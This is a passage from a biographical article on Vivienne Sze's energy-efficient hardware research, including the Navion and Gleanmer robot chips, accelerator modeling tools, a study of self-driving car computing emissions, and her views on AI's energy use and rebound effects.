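Building a chip for every idea would take years, so much of Sze's later work with Emer has been on software that estimates a design's performance in advance. Timeloop takes a description of an accelerator and a network layer, searches for a good mapping of the layer onto the accelerator, and counts how often that mapping uses each memory and arithmetic circuit. Its energy estimates came within 8% of those from a more detailed NVIDIA model on 107 test workloads. Sze and Emer published Accelergy in 2019 with their student Yannan Nellie Wu. It estimates the energy of each component, and designers can combine these estimates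 with Timeloop's counts.

The group then extended this approach to other kinds of hardware. Sparseloop (2022) models accelerators that exploit zeros. CiMLoop (2024), by the doctoral student Tanner Andrulis with Emer and Sze, models compute-in-memory chips, which do arithmetic inside the memory so that they don't have to move the weights. It won the best paper award at that year's International Symposium on Performance Analysis of Systems and Software (ISPASS).

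Two designs from 2023 again dealt with zeros, which are hard to exploit when they fall in irregular places. HighLight, with Wu as first author, builds complicated patterns of zeros from simple ones, so that fairly simple hardware can skip them. Tailors, by Fisher Xue and colleagues, overbooks a chip's buffer the way airlines overbook flights. It loads blocks of data that would be too large if they had no zeros, since most are expected to contain enough zeros to fit.

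The group's publications page lists no accelerator papers for 2025, when its work was on robots and eye tracking. In February 2026, Sze and Emer returned to the mapping problem with Andrulis and another student, Michael Gilbert. *The Turbo-Charged Mapper* (2026) describes a way to search the full set of mappings and find the best one. Earlier tools often found a good mapping but not the best. *Fast and Fusiest* (2026) deals with fusion, in which an accelerator passes results from one layer to the next without sending them to off-chip memory. LoopTree, a 2024 paper by Gilbert, Wu, Emer and Sze, also dealt with fusion.

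### Teaching and honors

Sze and Emer first taught their MIT course, Hardware Architecture for Deep Learning, in fall 2017, and it was still running in 2025. In 2017 they also published a long survey with Chen and Yang, *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*. A textbook with the same title followed in June 2020.

MIT promoted Sze to associate professor in February 2017 and gave her tenure in 2020. The Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group lists among her awards a 2016 Air Force young investigator award, MIT's 2019 Edgerton Faculty Award, and research awards from Google, Facebook and Qualcomm. In 2020 she received the first Rising Star Award from ACM-W, the Association for Computing Machinery's organization for women in computing, for techniques that connect the design of algorithms and hardware.

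## Robot chips, public views on AI's energy cost and present role, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 Sze has also designed chips that help small robots navigate. She works with Sertac Karaman, an MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics who directs the university's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. A miniature drone's battery can supply only about 100 milliwatts, and the motors use most of that. According to MIT News' *Chip upgrade helps miniature drones navigate*, the pair's first navigation design ran on a reconfigurable chip and drew 2 watts. They then designed a custom chip, Navion, which they presented in June 2018.

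### Navion

Navion estimates where a drone is and which way it faces, without satellite positioning. Suleiman, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Navion*, describe three stages:

1. The vision stage finds corners in the camera images and follows up to 200 of them from frame to frame. With two cameras, it also works out how far away they are.
2. The inertial stage adds up the accelerometer and gyroscope readings between selected frames, called keyframes.
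3. The final stage looks for the path over the last 20 keyframes that best fits both the images and the inertial readings.

The inertial readings help when the camera has too little to follow, such as when the drone faces a white wall.

The team compressed the stored images and avoided storing zeros, which reduced the memory needed by a factor of 4.1, to about 0.8 megabytes. Navion can therefore keep all its data on the chip. The final stage still uses 64-bit numbers, because the uncertainty in the estimate grows along the path and 32 bits weren't precise enough.

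The chip measures 20 square millimeters and uses a 65-nanometer process. On a public set of drone recordings, it processed pairs of 752-by-480 images at the recorded 20 frames per second using an average of 2 milliwatts, or about 0.1 millijoules per frame. At its top speed of 171 frames per second, it drew 24 milliwatts (the figure MIT publicized), or about 0.14 millijoules per frame. Navion also has more than 250 adjustable settings, and tuning these to each recording improved its energy efficiency by a further factor of 2.5. Amr Suleiman, the first author, won the best student paper award at the 2018 Symposium on VLSI Circuits.

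### Ellipsoids in place of cubes

Navion maps only the corners it has tracked. To plan a safe path, a robot also needs to know which space is empty and which it hasn't seen yet. An occupancy map records all of this.

OctoMap, a widely used mapping program, divides space into cubes and uses depth measurements to estimate the probability that each cube is occupied. Each pixel in a depth image holds the distance to the nearest surface in one direction, so it defines a ray with free space along its length and an occupied point at its end. A 640-by-480 image has more than 300,000 rays, and the program has to follow each one through the map. Because the rays spread out from the camera, the program accesses scattered memory locations and often has to fetch data from off-chip memory.

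Li, Karaman and Sze (2023), in *GMMap*, replaced the cubes with Gaussians, which are soft-edged ellipsoids that can stretch to fit a surface. One long ellipsoid can cover a region that would take many cubes. Some ellipsoids mark occupied space and others mark free space. The probability that a point is occupied works out as

p = (A + 0.5 × U) / (A + F + U)

where A is the total weight of the occupied ellipsoids at that point, F is the total weight of the free ones, and U is a fixed weight that stands for "unexplored". Where no ellipsoid reaches, A and F are both zero and p is 0.5, meaning unknown. If A is 8 and F and U are both 1, to take made-up numbers, p is 8.5 / 10, or 0.85.

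GMMap used at least 69% less energy than earlier methods, and its map of the first floor of MIT's Stata Center took up 296 kilobytes. But running it on existing embedded processors still took more than 2 watts.

### Gleanmer

Gleanmer, presented in June 2026, is a chip built to run GMMap. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gleanmer*, explain how it builds a map:

1. It reads each depth image once, pixel by pixel. It compares each pixel only with its neighbors, joins pixels that lie along a line into segments, and joins segments in adjacent rows into ellipsoids. It then discards the pixels, so it never stores a whole image.
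2. It adds ellipsoids for the free space in front of each surface. The earlier method worked from thousands of line segments, while Gleanmer samples a few rays from each finished ellipsoid. This reduces the energy of building the map by 22 to 63%.
3. When the robot sees the same object from a new angle, some new ellipsoids overlap old ones. The chip merges them directly, without going back to the original pixels.
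4. The whole map stays in a 512-kilobyte buffer on the chip. A 44-kilobyte cache holds the part in current use, which makes map building 4 to 7 times faster.

A robot planning a route has to check many points along it. Gleanmer looks up 16 neighboring points together, since they mostly involve the same ellipsoids, which cuts the energy used per check by 74 to 81%. The team also shortened most of the numbers that describe an ellipsoid from 32 bits to 19. They kept the numbers for its shape at 32 bits because rounding them could have made the calculations fail.

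The chip measures 2 by 2 millimeters and uses a 16-nanometer process. Fu and colleagues tested it on three scenes:

| | Office room | City | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 331 | 88 | 122 |
| Power while building the map | 3.7 mW | 4.5 mW | 5.3 mW |
| Map size | 66 KB | 356 KB | 203 KB |
| Accuracy | 96% | 99% | 96% |

Checking points in a finished map took 5.7 milliwatts in every scene. The accuracy figure is the chance that the map rates a randomly chosen occupied point as more likely to be occupied than a randomly chosen free one, so guessing would score 50%. The software version scored the same on all three scenes.

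In these bench tests, a laptop streamed the depth images to the chip on a test board, as Fu and colleagues show on the project's website. The three scenes came from existing datasets. MIT EECS's *New chip could help tiny robots traverse complex environments* reports that the chip can also map from live iPhone data. Gleanmer needs the camera's position for every image, which a robot would have to get from something like Navion.

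The "under 6 milliwatts" figure also excludes the chip's input and output circuits and its clock generator. These draw another 38 milliwatts while the chip builds a map and 85 while it answers queries, for totals of about 43 and 91 milliwatts. The 2008 video decoder's headline figure had a similar omission, but it matters more here because the smallest robots the team has in mind run on tens of milliwatts and would also have to power a depth camera.

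### Is the comparison with OMU fair?

Fu and colleagues report that Gleanmer uses at least 44 times less power than OMU, an accelerator for OctoMap that Jia, Yang and colleagues designed at Harvard and Peking University (*OMU*, 2022). The figure comes from dividing the 251 milliwatts OMU uses to build a map by the 5.7 milliwatts Gleanmer uses to query one. Comparing the power both chips use to build a map gives a factor of about 56.

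The comparison isn't direct, because Jia and colleagues estimated OMU's power from its finished layout, whereas the MIT team measured a manufactured chip. OMU also ran a different algorithm on different scenes. Its designers ran the clock at 1 gigahertz to maximize speed, and at about 60 frames per second the chip was twice as fast as they needed. Running it at half speed would have cut its power use by perhaps half.

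Other differences favor OMU. OMU's 12-nanometer process is newer, and its frame rate is for images with a quarter as many pixels. Gleanmer would therefore probably keep a large advantage in a fair test, but much of that advantage would come from replacing cubes with ellipsoids.

NVIDIA's Jetson TX2 is a closer comparison in one respect, because that small computer also ran GMMap on a 16-nanometer chip. Using both its main and graphics processors, it averaged 4.7 watts while building a map, about a thousand times as much as Gleanmer. But unlike Gleanmer's accelerator, which is built for one program, the Jetson can run almost any program.

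### Data centers on wheels

Sze and Karaman have also looked at much larger robots. With Soumya Sudhakar, a doctoral student they both advise, they estimated the emissions from the computers in self-driving cars. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, which appeared in *IEEE Micro* in January 2023, start from a simple product:

G = α × N × P × Q × I

G is the annual emissions, N is the number of cars, P is the power each car's computer uses, Q is the hours driven per day, and I is the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The constant α converts the units.

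In the study's main example, a billion cars each drive for one hour a day with a computer that draws 840 watts. The computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (1 billion × 0.84 kilowatts × 365 hours). At the study's average of 471 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit about 0.14 billion tonnes, the same as the study's figure for all data centers in 2018.

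The cars would match data centers in emissions but would use 50% more electricity than the estimated 205 TWh that data centers used in 2018. The study's emissions figure for data centers implies about 680 grams per kilowatt-hour, well above the average it uses for cars. The cars would match the data centers' electricity use if each car's computer drew only about 560 watts.

A billion self-driving cars are also a long way off; the US had approved 1,400 for testing in 2019. To allow for the uncertainty, Sudhakar and colleagues ran a million simulations with varying inputs. They assumed that 95% of the world's 1.2 billion vehicles were self-driving and each typically ran ten vision tasks on eight cameras, 60 times a second. The simulated emissions averaged about twice those of data centers in 2018.

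According to the abstract, a car's computer could draw at most 1.2 kilowatts if emissions are to stay below the data-center level in 90% of scenarios. That limit seems too high, because with the study's own average inputs, 1.2 kilowatts produces emissions of about 0.19 billion tonnes, already above that level.

The study's projection to 2050 assumes that self-driving cars reach 95% of the market by then, that their computing workload doubles every three years and that electricity gets cleaner at the 2019 rate. To keep emissions at the 2018 data-center level, hardware efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years. Across ten existing and announced car computers, it was doubling every 2.8 years.

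Car companies don't publish their workloads, so the team had to model one. They measured a neural network on a desktop graphics card and scaled the result to a car computer using operations per second per watt, the measure Sze had criticized in 2020. They acknowledged its limits and said better hardware was too hard to get. They also left out the sensors, the manufacturing of the computers and the training of the networks, so the total footprint would be larger than their estimate for the same workload. They asked companies to publish at least the power their computers draw.

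Estimates of data centers' electricity use are now much higher. *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI* (Bashir, Donti and colleagues, 2024), which Sze co-wrote, puts it at 460 TWh in 2022. Different groups produced the 2018 and 2022 figures, so some of the increase may come from differences in method. *Powering Data* (Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers could use nearly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030. The billion cars would use about two-thirds of the 2022 figure and less than a third of the 2030 one.

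### What she has said about AI's energy use

Sze's public comments on AI mostly concern its energy use and who can afford to run it. In *Q&A*, an MIT News interview (Martineau, 2021), she compared the roughly 2,500 watts needed to process a self-driving car's sensor data with the single watt a smartphone can use for computing. She said closing that gap would mean rethinking both software and hardware.

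She went into more detail on a 2023 podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry program of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. She said that people who design algorithms care about accuracy but should also "factor in energy consumption." They could start by finding the layers of a neural network that use the most energy and changing only those.

Sze said that ChatGPT's model had hundreds of billions of parameters and took millions of dollars to train, much of it spent on electricity. She added that inference could use even more energy in total because the model runs so many times, and mentioned speculation that inference cost millions of dollars a month. These figures were rough and secondhand, and came from early in ChatGPT's history.

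Sze has argued for years that more AI should run on people's own devices. Her slides for *Energy-Efficient AI* (Sze, 2019) already listed communication, privacy and latency as the reasons. She explained on the podcast that AI on a phone works in places with poor networks, and that medical or financial data can stay where it is collected. A fast-moving robot may not have time to wait for a distant server and would be in danger if the connection failed.

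But running AI locally doesn't always lower emissions. *The Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design* (2024) cites the self-driving car study as a reason to consider the global effects of chips. It also points to research suggesting that training models on devices can emit more carbon than training them in the cloud, where the hardware is more efficient. This is compatible with Sze's position because her examples are mostly about inference, not training.

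She also wants chips to be flexible enough to last. People keep a car much longer than a phone, she said on the podcast, so a car's computer has to be able to run neural networks that don't exist yet. A longer life also spreads the carbon emitted in making the chip over more years. But flexibility usually requires some extra energy, as it did in Eyeriss v2, and she described balancing the two as an open challenge.

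### Could efficiency increase energy use?

A common objection to this kind of work is that cheaper computing leads people to do more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. The paradox is named after the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply the argument to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They say that AI's effect on the climate also depends on business incentives, policy and social norms, and that looking only at direct emissions misses much of it.

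Sze has co-written two papers that discuss how efficiency gains can fail to reduce AI's total energy use. In the self-driving car study, she and her co-authors warn that if engineers make a network twice as fast, carmakers may run it twice as often for safety, which would cancel the saving. Bashir and colleagues, including Sze, go further, writing that efficiency gains have not reduced generative AI's total energy use because of rebound effects, and that a narrow focus on efficiency can make the problem worse by encouraging growth. They still call such gains critical, but want companies and governments to weigh the benefits of each use of AI against its environmental impact. For example, they would compare a chatbot's answer with an ordinary web search. The paper has eight authors, so it doesn't represent Sze's views alone.

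The history of data centers fits both sides of the argument. Between 2010 and 2018, their capacity grew sixfold while their electricity use barely rose, from 194 to 204 TWh, mainly because of better efficiency. By 2022, their electricity use had more than doubled from its 2018 level. Demand eventually grew faster than efficiency, but these totals don't separate out the demand that better efficiency created.

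The objection is weaker for Sze's smallest chips. A billion Gleanmers running all year at 91 milliwatts each, including input and output circuits, would use about 0.8 TWh, so even very wide adoption would add little to energy use. The objection applies more to cars and data centers, where each device uses far more power.

MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* reports research that found that AI's main climate risk is the economic growth it may bring, since more output means more energy use throughout the economy. If that is right, making AI itself more efficient would barely change the outcome.

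### Present role

Sze became a full professor on July 1, 2024, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2024 Promotions* (2024). Her course with Emer on hardware for deep learning now counts toward the department's graduate qualifying exam. She still gives talks on efficient computing, including one at the University of Pennsylvania in April 2025. She also sat on a panel about hardware and software at the workshop for the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions*.

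She co-advises many of her students. The Energy-Efficient Multimedia Systems Group lists Sudhakar, Zih-Sing Fu and Peter Zhi Xuan Li as students she advises with Karaman, and Tanner Andrulis as one she advises with Emer. Fu and Li are Gleanmer's two lead authors. Jamie Koerner works with her and Thomas Heldt, another MIT professor, on tracking eye movements with ordinary phones and tablets. They hope changes in measures such as reaction time could help doctors diagnose and monitor Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease without the expensive equipment that clinics have used.
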